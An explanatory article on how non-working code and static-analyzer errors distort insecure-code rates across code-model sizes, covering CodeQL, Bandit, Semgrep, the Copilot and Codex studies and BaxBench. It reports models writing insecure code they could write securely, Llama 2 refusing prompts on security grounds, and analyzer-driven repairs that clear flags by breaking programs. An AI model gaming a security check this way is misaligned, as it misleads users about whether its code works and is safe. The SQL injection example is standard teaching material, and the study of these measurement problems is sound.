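# How working code and static-analyzer errors distort insecure-code rates across model sizes

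## How insecure-code rates are measured and why their trend with model size matters

Code models are language models trained on large amounts of source code that can write programs from a comment, a function name or a plain request. GitHub Copilot, released in June 2021, is an early and prominent example that suggests code inside a programmer's editor. Much of the public code used to train such models contains security flaws, and the models reproduce some of them. Researchers measure how often this happens by asking a model for many programs and reporting its insecure-code rate, the share of those programs that they judge to contain a security weakness.

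A scale trend is the change in a rate, here the rate of insecure code, as model size, training or coding ability grows. If the insecure-code rate falls as models get better at programming, insecure code is one more kind of mistake that better models will make less often. If the rate stays level or rises while the code improves in other respects, waiting for better models will not help, and developers will have to deliberately train or check for security. However, the rate measures security only indirectly. It depends on which outputs researchers count and what their tools can detect, and both can change as models get better at writing code that works.

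### A catalogue of weaknesses

Calling a program insecure requires some list of the things that make it so. The usual one is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered public catalogue of types of software weakness that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE's *CWE-89*, for instance, is the entry for SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases, and the weakness arises when a program builds such a command out of text from outside without neutralizing the characters that have a special meaning in SQL. Three lines of Python are enough:

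```
name = request.args.get("name")
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

When a visitor to this web page types `Smith`, the database returns Smith's orders. Typing `x' OR 'a'='a` instead closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everybody's orders. The standard fix is a parameterized query, which sends the command and the name to the database separately so that the database never treats the name as part of the command.

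CWE entries form a tree that runs from very abstract types down to specific variants, and one piece of code often fits several of them. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), a study of Copilot, gives the example of a shopping-list program in C that asks how many items the user wants and reserves memory for that many without checking the number. The paper lists five CWEs that could apply, from improper input validation to integer overflow. Checking each program for one particular CWE can therefore give a different insecure-code rate from checking for all of them, even on identical code.

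### How a static analyzer reaches a verdict

Reading thousands of programs by hand is slow, so many studies use a static analyzer, a tool that looks for weaknesses in source code without running it. Each report of a weakness is called a flag. Analyzers differ a good deal in how they work.

Bandit, an analyzer for Python, is a simple case. According to PyCQA, the developer group that maintains it, Bandit parses each file into a syntax tree, which represents the code's grammatical structure, and then runs small checks on the parts of the tree. The check for SQL injection, *B608*, looks for strings resembling SQL commands that the program builds from pieces. The second line of the example matches regardless of where `name` came from. Bandit gives such a match low confidence, or medium if the program uses the string in one of Python's standard calls for executing a database command.

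Semgrep also works by matching patterns. Semgrep's *Stop grepping code* explains that a rule contains a pattern that looks like ordinary code, with placeholders for the parts that may vary. Semgrep parses the pattern and the program into trees with the same parser, then searches the program's tree for the pattern. It recognizes some code that looks different but means the same. In an example from Semgrep's documentation, a search for the number 2 also finds `x = 1; y = x + 1`.

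CodeQL, GitHub's own analyzer, can also trace how data moves through a program. According to GitHub's *About CodeQL*, it first converts the code into a database that holds the code's syntax tree and graphs of its data flow and control flow, then runs queries against that database. CodeQL reads Python source files directly, but for compiled languages such as C it collects its information by monitoring the compiler during the build, so a C program normally has to build before CodeQL can analyze it.

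Many of CodeQL's security queries search for a path from a source, where untrusted data enters the program, to a sink, an operation that becomes dangerous if such data reaches it. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, the CodeQL query for SQL injection in Python, requires such a path. In the example, the first line is the source and the third is the sink. The second line inserts the visitor's text into a longer string before it reaches the sink. CodeQL handles this with taint tracking, which GitHub's *About data flow analysis* defines as following both the untrusted data and whatever derives from it.

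Without the third line, the program builds a dangerous string but never runs it. Bandit still flags the string, but CodeQL doesn't because it finds no sink. If the first line is deleted instead, and `name` is just a parameter of a function that nothing else in the file calls, CodeQL has no source and again generally reports nothing.

In *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a thread on CodeQL's public GitHub issue page, a programmer reported a case of this difference as a fault. Bandit had flagged a function that CodeQL passed. Someone replied that the function only created and returned a string, which is harmless in isolation. Further detail from the programmer revealed that CodeQL also had no model of DataFrames, the tables in the widely used library Pandas, so it could not track data through them. The person replying guessed that Bandit's looser matching finds more weaknesses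 but also raises more false alarms.

Recall and precision describe these errors. Recall is the share of insecure programs that the analyzer flags, and precision is the share of flagged programs that are actually insecure. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 40 are insecure, and an analyzer flags 30, of which 24 are insecure. Its recall is 24/40, or 60%, and its precision is 24/30, or 80%. A study that counted only flags would report an insecure-code rate of 30% when the true rate is 40%. Detecting this gap requires a more reliable check of the same programs, such as the exploits that *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses alongside analyzer flags.

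The rate also depends on its denominator, which can be all outputs, only those that compile, or only those that work. If 20 of the 100 programs do not compile and all 30 flagged programs do, the rate is 30% over all outputs and 37.5% over those that compile.

### The Copilot study of 2021

Pearce and colleagues tested Copilot in August 2021, during its technical preview. That version is long out of date, but their test design became a standard one. They wrote 89 scenarios, each a short, incomplete program that an obvious completion could make vulnerable to one particular CWE. They took the software weaknesses from MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous, leaving out seven that the method could not handle or that overlapped with others. For each scenario, they requested up to 25 completions from Copilot, added each one to the scenario's code, and checked the result for that CWE.

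The scenarios fell into three groups. The largest covered 18 software CWEs in C and Python. Another varied the wording and surroundings of the prompt for a single SQL injection task. The last consisted of hardware design tasks in Verilog, a language much rarer in public code.

| Group | Scenarios | Completions at 25 each | Programs kept | Vulnerable | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 CWEs, C and Python | 54 | 1,350 | 1,084 | 477 | 44.0% |
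| One SQL task, varied prompts | 17 | 425 | 407 | 152 | 37.3% |
| Hardware, Verilog | 18 | 450 | 198 | 56 | 28.3% |
| All | 89 | 2,225 | 1,689 | 685 | 40.6% |

The overall rate is given as approximately 40% in the paper's abstract and 40.73% in its text, slightly higher than the groups' combined rate. Rates varied widely by language and type of weakness. In the largest group, about half of the C programs were vulnerable, compared with 38% of the Python programs. The rate was 19% for cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker plant code in a web page, and 60% for path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder.

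The researchers marked 32 of the 89 scenarios by hand rather than with CodeQL, including every Verilog one, because suitable tools did not exist or because the weakness depended on context that CodeQL could not examine. For example, whether a file upload is dangerous depends on the application.

What the 40% means depends on the counting rules:

- The authors discarded completions with serious syntax errors, that is, those that would not compile or parse. They also kept only distinct programs.
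- Where a simple edit, such as adding or removing a brace, would make a program compile, a script made the edit automatically and the program stayed in.
- CodeQL looked only for the CWE that the scenario targeted. A login function with a safe database query and badly protected passwords would pass as non-vulnerable in an SQL injection scenario.
- Nobody tested whether the programs were correct. If the prompt asked for code to delete a record and Copilot wrote code to update one, this had no effect on the verdict.
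- A program counted as vulnerable only if it definitely contained the weakness.

The last rule covered unfinished code. Copilot sometimes stopped partway, for instance after building an SQL string unsafely but before passing it to the database. The researchers thought such a program would probably have been vulnerable if Copilot had continued, but they classed it as non-vulnerable because the unsafe string never reached a database. Likewise, if a completion called an undefined function, such as `construct_sql()`, they assumed that the function contained no weakness and classed the completion as non-vulnerable.

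Pearce and colleagues adopted this rule to avoid overstating the problem, which is a sensible precaution when testing one product at one date. It makes the 40% a cautious figure, although they acknowledge that CodeQL may occasionally have flagged safe code. But the rule can distort comparisons between models. A weaker model will probably leave more programs unfinished and call more functions that don't exist, and the rule tends to count these failures as secure programs. Code that is too broken to parse is instead excluded from the denominator. Two models equally prone to writing insecure code could therefore receive different rates because their code fails in different ways.

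The Verilog scenarios show how many outputs can be excluded. The researchers kept 198 Verilog programs, 44% of the number they requested, compared with 96% for the SQL task. One scenario produced no valid programs. Some programs were missing because they failed to compile, and others because Copilot did not always offer 25 distinct suggestions. The researchers report that Copilot struggled to write valid Verilog and often mixed in syntax from related languages. Verilog also had the lowest insecure-code rate, but we can't tell from these numbers whether that is connected to the missing programs, because the hardware scenarios targeted different weaknesses and the researchers marked them by hand.

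Variants of the design remain in use. *The Language of Security* (2026) also relies on CodeQL, but counts a program as vulnerable if CodeQL detects any CWE in it. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) checks for MITRE's Top 25 weaknesses, using GPT-4o for those that CodeQL has trouble detecting and CodeQL for the rest.

### Codex, and what a flat trend might mean

Pearce and colleagues tested a single product, so their study doesn't show a trend with model size. The first well-known attempt to measure one came from OpenAI, whose Codex models were the basis of Copilot. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) compared Codex models with 12 million to 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers usually counted to measure a model's size. Programming ability rose steeply with size. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with tests,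 the smallest model solved 2.0% at the first attempt and the largest solved 28.8%.

Chen and colleagues wanted to identify the problems that such gains would not fix or would make worse, so they needed to separate misalignment from incompetence. A model that writes bad code because it can do no better is merely incompetent. They call a model misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, and it is capable both of outputting A and of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B. A model also counts as capable if a better prompt, or further training on a small amount of data, would bring out the skill. They offered these conditions as sufficient but not final.

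Chen and colleagues expected Codex to be misaligned in this sense because it was trained to continue text the way similar text on GitHub continues. They predicted that it would follow buggy code with buggy code and insecure code with insecure code, even if it could write something better.

They tested the prediction for bugs first. Before each HumanEval problem they placed three solved examples, which were correct in one version of the prompt and subtly wrong in the other, with errors such as counting one step too few. Codex did worse after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. An explicit instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The better score after correct examples shows what the model could do, which is direct evidence of the first condition. For the second condition, they assumed that a little extra training would teach the model to detect the instruction.

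The SQL scenarios in the Copilot study provide a rough counterpart for security. With the basic prompt, 6 of 25 programs were vulnerable. When Pearce and colleagues added an unrelated but safe database function to the file, the count fell to 0 of 18, and when the added function was vulnerable, it rose to 17 of 18. So Copilot could write the safe query, but whether it did depended heavily on the neighboring code. Asking for the task to be done "in a secure manner" did not help, as 10 of 25 programs were vulnerable. Pearce and colleagues warn that the numbers per scenario may be too small for statistical conclusions, which matters much more for the difference between 6 and 10 of 25 than for the difference between 0 and 17 of 18.

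In their own security test, Chen and colleagues gave Codex models of various sizes five prompts asking for code that sets up encryption through different software libraries, and collected about 30,000 samples. Some prompts asked for keys for RSA, an encryption method whose strength depends on key length, and the researchers counted keys shorter than 2,048 bits as clearly insecure. Other prompts asked for AES, a cipher that can run in several modes, and the researchers counted ECB mode as clearly insecure. They chose these criteria because cryptographers agree on them and a program can check them.

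Chen and colleagues found that models of every size frequently chose clearly insecure settings. They saw no robust trend across one order of magnitude in model size, and took this to suggest that insecure code, "at least in this case, is an alignment issue". They also called for a larger study covering the most common weaknesses. Pearce and colleagues presented their study as a response to that call, although it could not address model size.

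Inferring an alignment issue from a flat trend requires an unstated argument. Larger models are better at programming, so if choosing secure settings depended on programming ability, the share of insecure ones should fall with size. It does not fall, so something else must determine the choice, most likely how common each setting is in the training data. This is plausible for RSA keys, because typing 2048 takes no more skill than typing 1024, but less so for weaknesses in general. The trend would also be flat if none of the models could write the secure version, and in that case the definition's first condition would fail. Capability therefore needs separate evidence, such as the improvement after correct examples in the test with bugs.

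The argument takes a flat insecure-code rate as evidence that greater ability could have improved security but did not. That inference also requires that ability not raise the rate in some other way, because such an increase could hide an improvement in security. Most insecure-code rates have trouble meeting this requirement.

Two hypothetical models each write 100 programs. Only 40 of the small model's programs are complete enough to contain the dangerous operation, and 20 of those perform it insecurely. The large model completes 80, and 20 of those are insecure. If unfinished programs count as secure, both models have an insecure-code rate of 20%, even though the large model handles the operation safely three times out of four and the small one only half the time. A reader could wrongly conclude from the equal rates that ability does nothing for security. If the large model had also handled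 the operation safely only half the time, its rate would have been 40%, and the reader could have mistaken the increase for misalignment getting worse with size.

Chen and colleagues were aware of at least part of this problem. They removed some samples that they expected to fail when run, because models of different sizes vary in how often their code runs. Their criteria also left little room for misclassification, since a key length or the name of a mode can be read directly from the code. The flat trend is therefore fairly credible, but only within the narrow scope of five prompts and two kinds of setting. They also caution that a sample that passes is not necessarily secure, and that their figures probably understate the true rate.

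SQL injection and most of the other weaknesses in the Copilot study are harder to measure this way. The result depends on whether the program is complete, whether the analyzer can connect a source to a sink, and how the researcher treats code that breaks off or calls something that does not exist. To measure how these weaknesses change with model size, researchers need to separate changes in security from changes in coding ability. For example, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compares how often a model's code appears to work with how often that code also passes security tests.

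## What a reported rate is made of

In the example of the two models with equal 20% rates, unfinished code hid a difference in security. When a static analyzer labels code as secure or insecure, its errors also affect the rate. A short formula separates these effects.

### Sorting the outputs

The formula divides a model's programs into functional ones, which pass the tests of their intended behavior, and broken ones. It needs five quantities:

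- F is the share of all programs that are functional.
- v is the share of functional programs that are insecure.
- r is the analyzer's recall, the share of insecure functional programs that it flags.
- e is the analyzer's false-positive rate, the share of secure functional programs that it flags.
- u is the share of broken programs that it flags.

Suppose an invented model writes 1,000 programs, with F = 0.70, v = 0.40, r = 0.60, e = 0.10 and u = 0.20. Then 700 programs work, of which 280 are insecure and 420 secure. The analyzer flags 168 of the insecure ones and, wrongly, 42 of the secure ones. It also flags 60 of the 300 broken programs. That makes 270 flags, so the reported rate R is 27%. In general:

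```
R = F × [v × r + (1 − v) × e] + (1 − F) × u
```

The expression in square brackets is the flag rate among functional programs. The formula is therefore an average of two flag rates, one for functional and one for broken programs, weighted by how many of each the model writes. A study that counts only functional programs reports the bracket alone:

```
R(functional) = v × r + (1 − v) × e
```

In the example this is 210 flags among 700 programs, or 30%. The true figures are 40% of functional programs and 28% of all outputs. The reported 27% is close to 28% by luck, because the analyzer missed 112 insecure programs and flagged 102 that were secure or broken, and these errors nearly cancel.

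The functional-only formula is standard in medical statistics. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it for a diagnostic test by adding the true cases that the test detects to the healthy people it wrongly marks as ill. The paper then solves the formula for the true rate, but calculating that rate requires good estimates of r and e. Missed cases and false positives can cancel exactly, as *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* (Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues, 2022) shows. A test with a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10% gives a disease rate of 25% when the true rate is 25%, although many of the people it marks as ill are healthy. When the true rate is 10%, the same test gives 16%.

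The term for broken programs has no medical counterpart, because a patient either has the disease or doesn't, while it is often unclear whether a broken program is insecure. Nobody can attack a server that never starts, but a programmer might repair one line and deploy it with the flaw still in it. The formula doesn't depend on settling this, because for broken programs it uses only the rate at which the analyzer flags them.

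Studies differ in how much of this term their rates include. *LLM-CSEC* (2025), a study of generated C and C++ code, divides the number of vulnerable files by the number of generated files, including several that did not compile. The 2021 Copilot study also included some broken programs in its denominator, and its lenient rule for unfinished code pushes u towards zero.

### Four invented comparisons

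Each row of this table compares two invented models, with the small model's value before the arrow and the large model's after it. A single value applies to both. In the first row the analyzer never flags broken programs (u = 0), and in the other rows every program works.

| Distortion | F | v | r | e | Reported rate R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rise from the denominator | 0.30 → 0.90 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 12% → 36% |
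| Hidden improvement | 1 | 0.50 → 0.25 | 0.30 → 0.60 | 0 | 15% → 15% |
| Hidden worsening | 1 | 0.25 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.30 | 0 | 15% → 15% |
| False rise from false alarms | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 → 0.25 | 18.5% → 32.5% |

**False rise from the denominator.** Suppose a small and a large model each write 1,000 programs, of which 300 and 900 work, respectively. For both models, 40% of the working programs are insecure, and the analyzer flags exactly those. It flags 120 programs from the small model and 360 from the large one, so the share of all programs flagged triples from 12% to 36%. This rise is accurate for someone who uses every working program, because they end up with three times as many insecure ones. It is false only if taken to mean that the large model's working code is less secure.

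The distortion can also go the other way. As F increases, programs move from broken to functional, so R rises only if the analyzer flags functional programs more often than broken ones. If it flagged 60% of the broken programs in this comparison rather than none, the reported rate would fall from 54% for the small model to 42% for the large one, even though their working code was equally secure.

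A pattern-matching analyzer such as Bandit can have a high flag rate among broken programs, because it flags a suspicious SQL string whether or not the program around it runs. The results in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* imply that either broken or working programs can have the higher flag rate. On BaxBench, a benchmark of small web applications, Semgrep flagged about 35% of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's broken programs and 83% of its working ones, though only 12 worked. For the larger Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 38% and 37%, so a change in F would hardly have affected the rate. On RiskyPy, a set of Python tasks, the analyzers flagged all 8 of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's broken programs and 90% of its working ones. The first and last cases rest on very few programs, but they are enough to show that we can't assume in advance which group has the higher flag rate.

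**Hidden improvement.** The small model writes 500 insecure programs and the analyzer finds 150 of them. The large model writes only 250, but the analyzer again finds 150, so the reported rate is unchanged even though the insecure share has halved. This could happen if the large model's mistakes are more often in conventional code that the analyzer's rules cover, for example because it calls a standard database library where the small model used an obscure one.

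**Hidden worsening.** The number of insecure programs doubles from 250 for the small model to 500 for the large one, but the analyzer's recall halves, perhaps because the large model spreads the path from source to sink over several functions. The analyzer therefore flags 150 programs for each model.

A flat reported rate of 15% is therefore compatible with a true insecure share that halves, doubles or stays the same. When Chen and colleagues argued from the flat Codex trend, their simple criteria left little room for such errors. The same inference from CodeQL flags for SQL injection would be much weaker.

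**False alarms can make the insecure-code rate appear to rise with model size.** Each model writes 300 insecure programs, and the analyzer flags 150 of them. It also flags 35 of the small model's 700 secure programs and 175 of the large model's 700. The extra 140 flags could come from harmless features that the large model adds and that match an analyzer rule.

Researchers can find this last distortion by checking the flagged programs by hand, because the share of flags that are correct falls from 81% to 46%. To find the hidden improvement or the hidden worsening, where every flag is correct for both models, they also have to check programs that the analyzer passed.

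### Constant and differential error

An analyzer that makes many errors can still be useful for comparing models if it makes them at the same rate for each. Suppose that recall is 60% and the false-positive rate 10% for two models, and that the insecure share of functional programs falls from 40% for the first to 20% for the second. The reported rate over functional programs falls from 30% to 20%. The direction is right, but a drop of 20 percentage points has become one of 10. With the same r and e for both models, the functional-only formula gives

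```
R2 − R1 = (r − e) × (v2 − v1)
```

so the analyzer shrinks every difference by the factor r − e, here 0.5. The relative change shrinks too, from a half to a third. If there were no false alarms, the reported rates would be 24% and 12%, and the relative change would survive intact. Goldstein and colleagues make this point about diagnoses in medical records: if false positives are very rare, the ratio between two groups' rates is about right even when the records miss many cases.

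When r equals e, the analyzer flags the same share of programs whatever the true rate, so, as Edwards and colleagues note, the result carries no information about that rate. If e exceeds r, the reported trend runs opposite to the true one. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, the analyzers flagged 32% of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's working but exploitable BaxBench applications and, by the paper's counts, about 36% of those that withstood the exploits. The difference could easily be due to chance, but with percentages this close, the reported rate hardly changes with the true one.

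Epidemiologists call constant error of this kind non-differential misclassification. According to IARC's *Information bias*, a methods chapter from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, diagnostic errors that are equally common in both groups are expected to pull a comparison towards no difference, while errors that depend on the group can bias it in either direction. The chapter gives the example of firefighters, who probably undergo more medical screening than the general population, so studies may find more prostate cancer among them even if they don't develop it more often. Similarly, a large model whose code happens to suit the analyzer's rules may have a higher reported rate of insecure code even if it doesn't write insecure code more often.

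The rule describes what to expect on average, and chance can push a single study away from it. It also applies only to comparisons. *RoB-SPEO*, a tool for judging bias in studies of how common workplace hazards are, points out that constant error is enough to make a single rate too high or too low. For code, the rule covers only rates computed over functional programs. When the rate is computed over all outputs, a change in F can create a trend even if the analyzer judges every working program correctly, as in the first row of the table.

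When error is differential, so that r or e depends on which model wrote the code, the difference between two reported rates has a further component. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, writes out the split for language models that judge successive versions of AI agents, and traces it to epidemiological papers from 1954 and 1977. In the notation used here it is

```
R2 − R1 = (r1 − e1) × (v2 − v1)
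          + v2 × (r2 − r1) + (1 − v2) × (e2 − e1)
```

The first line is the true difference, shrunk as before. The second line is the part due to changes in recall and the false-positive rate. In the case of the hidden improvement, the first line is −7.5 points and the second is +7.5. In the case where false alarms create an apparent rise, the first line is zero and the whole 14-point increase comes from the second.

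The second line doesn't shrink when the two models are similar in security, so it matters most in close comparisons. Suppose the insecure share falls from 40% for the first model to 36% for the second. If the false-positive rate is 10% for both, but recall is 50% for the first and 55% for the second, the reported rate rises slightly, from 26.0% to 26.2%. A five-point difference in recall, which few studies could detect, has reversed the trend. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* (2008) makes the same point about epidemiology, where error that is only approximately constant need not bias a result towards no difference. It advises against assuming exactly constant error unless the facts logically guarantee it.

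A static analyzer applies the same rules to all code, but its recall can still differ between models because recall is an average over the weaknesses each model produces. Suppose an analyzer catches 90% of SQL injections and 10% of missing permission checks, and raises no false alarms. A small model writes 100 working programs, of which 20 contain an SQL injection and another 20 lack a permission check. The analyzer flags 18 and 2 of them, a recall of 50%. A large model halves the number of SQL injections but omits permission checks as often as before. The analyzer now flags 9 and 2 programs, a recall of 37%. The reported rate falls from 20% to 11%, while the true rate falls only from 40% to 30%. This differential error exaggerates a real improvement, even though the analyzer still catches the same share of each type of weakness.

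Li separates this effect of a changing mix from errors that depend on the author even within the same task, and finds evidence of such author-dependent errors in language-model judges. On a set of real software issues, the judges accepted failed fixes more often when a more capable agent had written them. In a test of customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point difference because it penalized a procedural habit that the reference score ignored. A judge's error can therefore change with the author even when the judge stays the same. These judges were assessing whether the work succeeded, so the results don't measure how large the effect is for security analyzers.

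A statistical correction doesn't help either if it assumes equal error rates for the models being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. For one of the LLM judges, the factor r − e was about 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models produced a negative difference with high confidence, although the true difference was positive.

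Goldstein and colleagues go further and treat differential error as the most defensible default, because researchers know recall and false-positive rates only from validation samples, usually small ones. For code models, a validation sample would need both flagged and unflagged programs from each model, because researchers can't infer the analyzer's error on one model's code from a sample of another's.

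## Outputs that do not compile or do not work

In the formula, u is the share of broken programs that the analyzer flags. It depends on how the programs are broken and on what the researchers do with them. Suppose a model writes the unsafe database query from the first example but forgets the last parenthesis:

```
name = request.args.get("name")
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
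cursor.execute(query
```

Python cannot parse this file. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi et al.) points out that an analyzer reports nothing on code that does not parse. The file counts as secure if researchers scan it without checking that it parses, and is excluded from the rate if they first discard code that does not parse. The script that repaired small errors in the 2021 Copilot study might have added the parenthesis, and the program would then have counted as vulnerable.

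Other faults do not stop the analyzer from reading the code. If the program has the parenthesis but imports a library that does not exist, Bandit still flags the SQL string, even though the program crashes before it reaches the query.

These choices can change the insecure-code rate substantially. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 60 run and 24 of those are insecure, while the other 40 all contain this unsafe query in some broken form. The insecure-code rate is 40% if the researchers drop the broken programs, 24% if they count them as secure, and 64% if the analyzer flags them all. For a model whose programs all run, the three rules give the same rate. The choice of rule therefore matters most for weak models and can create a trend between weak and strong ones.

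### C and C++ programs that do not build

A C or C++ program normally has to build before CodeQL can analyze it, because the source file does not contain everything needed to interpret it. The file also relies on other files, called headers, and on macros, which are abbreviations that the compiler expands before translating the code. The location of the headers and the meaning of some macros can depend on settings that the build passes to the compiler. CodeQL gets this information by intercepting the build process, according to GitHub's *CodeQL build options and steps for compiled languages*.

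GitHub has since added a CodeQL mode for C and C++ that needs no working build and instead infers the build settings from the files (*CodeQL can be enabled at scale on C/C++ repositories in public preview*, 2025). GitHub warns that the results may be less accurate if the code relies on many external libraries or on macros that the available headers do not define. New scans set up on GitHub's website use this mode by default, but the command-line version still tries to build the code unless the user tells it not to. Two studies that scan C programs with CodeQL may now treat the same program differently if it fails to build, so they need to state which mode they used.

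*LLM-CSEC* used CodeQL when the tool still had to build C and C++ code to analyze it. The study gave ten models 84 prompts for programs in these languages, and most of the prompts were based on a particular CWE. Some of the resulting files did not compile because they contained syntax errors, used unsupported libraries or were written for a different platform. CodeQL could not analyze these files, but they stayed in the denominator, so they effectively counted as secure.

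Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 2 and CodeLlama had the most files that did not compile, and CodeQL could not flag those files. The paper doesn't report what share of each model's files compiled, although its public repository lists the failed files. With the ordinary system prompt, Llama 2 and CodeLlama also had the lowest rates of vulnerable files, 10% and 13%. Llama 2 had 8 vulnerable files out of 83. If only half of the 83 compiled, its rate among compiled files would be about 19%, higher than the 14% reported for Llama 3. The failed files cannot explain the whole ranking, because Gemini had many of them and still had the highest rate, 34%, and its rate among compiled files must be higher than that.

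The study treats missing code differently from failed code. When the system prompt told Llama 2 that it was good at writing secure code, the model produced no code for 22 of the 84 prompts. It refused 17 on security grounds, and for the others it described the steps or asked for more detail. The insecure-code rate excludes these prompts, so Llama 2's improvement from 10% to 5% is a change from 8 of 83 files to 3 of 62. Several of the 22 prompts concerned buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. Buffer overflows were among the flaws CodeQL found most often in the study, so the remaining 62 prompts were probably easier to answer securely.

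The study keeps Llama 2 in the comparison on the grounds that its refusals show caution. That is reasonable if the question is how much insecure code a model gives its users. But a refusal is little evidence of whether the model can write the same program securely, which is what matters for deciding whether greater ability improves security.

### Attacks on running applications

BaxBench, the benchmark of small web applications, tests security more directly by running each program and attacking it. Each task comes with tests of the application's intended behavior and with exploits, which are attacks on the running server. The full benchmark has 392 tasks in six languages.

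Lunghi and colleagues used the 84 Python tasks that need only a single file. They ran each generated application in an isolated container with its own network. An application counted as working if it passed all the functional tests, and as insecure if at least one exploit succeeded. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (14 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-72B (72 billion) and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, which is substantially larger. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder-14B once per task because its output did not vary, which gave 84 applications. They ran the other two models three times per task, which gave 252 applications each.

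In the table, the counts follow from the published percentages, and the column for broken applications follows by subtraction.

| Model | Working | Exploited, of all | Exploited, of working | Exploited, of broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 12 of 84 (14.3%) | 22 of 84 (26.2%) | 8 of 12 (66.7%) | 14 of 72 (19.4%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67 of 252 (26.6%) | 84 of 252 (33.3%) | 41 of 67 (61.2%) | 43 of 185 (23.2%) |
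| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 166 of 252 (65.9%) | 81 of 252 (32.1%) | 68 of 166 (41.0%) | 13 of 86 (15.1%) |

Over all outputs, the smallest model looks safest, and the other two are about equal. But among working applications, the smallest model's are exploitable most often and DeepSeek's least often. The smallest model's overall rate is low because so few of its applications work.

For every model, exploits succeeded more often against working applications than against broken ones. Writing more working applications would therefore raise a model's overall rate (see the formula in section 2), even if the security of each group stayed the same. If both Qwen models wrote working applications as often as DeepSeek, and the rates in the last two columns did not change, exploits would succeed on about 51% of the 14B model's applications and 48% of the 72B model's, compared with 32% for DeepSeek. This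 estimate assumes that the additional working applications would be as exploitable as the existing ones, which nobody has tested.

The figures for the smallest model are very uncertain. With 8 of 12 applications exploitable, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 86%, which includes DeepSeek's 41%. Lunghi and colleagues consider 12 applications too few to interpret. The model's apparent advantage when all outputs are counted, six or seven percentage points on 84 tasks, could also easily be chance. The gap between Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek among working applications is better supported, but the three runs repeat the same tasks, so the totals overstate the evidence. Each model's working applications also come from a different mix of tasks.

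This comparison does not isolate the effect of model size, because DeepSeek also differs from the Qwen models in family and release date, and the smaller Qwen model is specialized for code while the larger one is not. The results do show that the choice of denominator can reverse a ranking even when the security test is a real attack, so better detection alone would not solve the problem.

Discarding every application that fails a functional test also excludes some that can be exploited, because an application can fail one test and still run well enough to be attacked. Of the 22 Qwen2.5-Coder-14B applications that were successfully exploited, 14 had failed a functional test, as the column for broken applications shows.

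### Repairs that break the program

The same study tested methods that use analyzer flags to make a model's code more secure. The models stay fixed in these tests, so we can see directly how the insecure-code rates change when more of the code is broken.

On BaxBench, the most frequent Semgrep flag is for the address the server listens on. The tasks require 0.0.0.0, which lets the server accept connections from outside the container, but Semgrep has a rule against it. A model that follows the rule typically switches to an address that only programs inside the container can reach. The functional tests then fail, and so do the exploits, because neither can connect to the server.

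One of the methods, FDSP, has the model put the analyzer's report into words, propose several fixes and apply them until the analyzer reports no issues. With Bandit as the analyzer, FDSP reduced the share of exploited applications to 0% for both Qwen models, but it also reduced the share of working applications to 0%, mainly by rewriting the address. If security is measured by successful exploits over all outputs, these broken applications count as perfectly secure.

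Steering, a method that Lunghi and colleagues propose, is a less extreme case that is easier to misread. It runs Semgrep after each line the model writes. When Semgrep flags something, Steering deletes the code from that line onward, adds the warning to the prompt and lets the model continue. With DeepSeek on BaxBench, this cut the share of exploited applications from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share of working applications also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share that both worked and withstood the exploits fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. Among working applications, about 40% were exploitable, almost the same as before. The prompt instructed the model to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task, but this rarely helped. In 83 cases across the three models, the address rule had triggered and the original application worked. The model removed the required address in 79 of them.

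The largest drop in flags came from using FDSP with Semgrep on RiskyPy, the set of 73 Python tasks. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the number of flagged programs fell from 54 (74.0%) to one (1.4%). Of the 72 unflagged programs, 34 worked and 38 did not, so about 52% of all 73 programs were unflagged but broken.

RiskyPy has no functional tests or exploits, so a language model, GPT-5.1, judged whether each program would work and whether it was secure. The number it judged secure rose from 35 to 51, but the number it judged both secure and working fell from 23 to 20. That small drop could be chance. Flags almost disappeared, but there was no sign that the model being tested was writing more programs that were both secure and usable.

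These verdicts are less certain than a demonstrated exploit. Two experts labeled 50 of the programs as secure or insecure and agreed on only 33. The judge agreed with them on about 85% of those 33.

### Methods that aim to produce secure code

Researchers have also developed methods that change the model or its prompts to make its code more secure. They have often measured security with CodeQL on one set of tasks and functionality on another. A method could therefore improve its security score by making the model write code that does nothing, since, as *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* notes, such code avoids every weakness.

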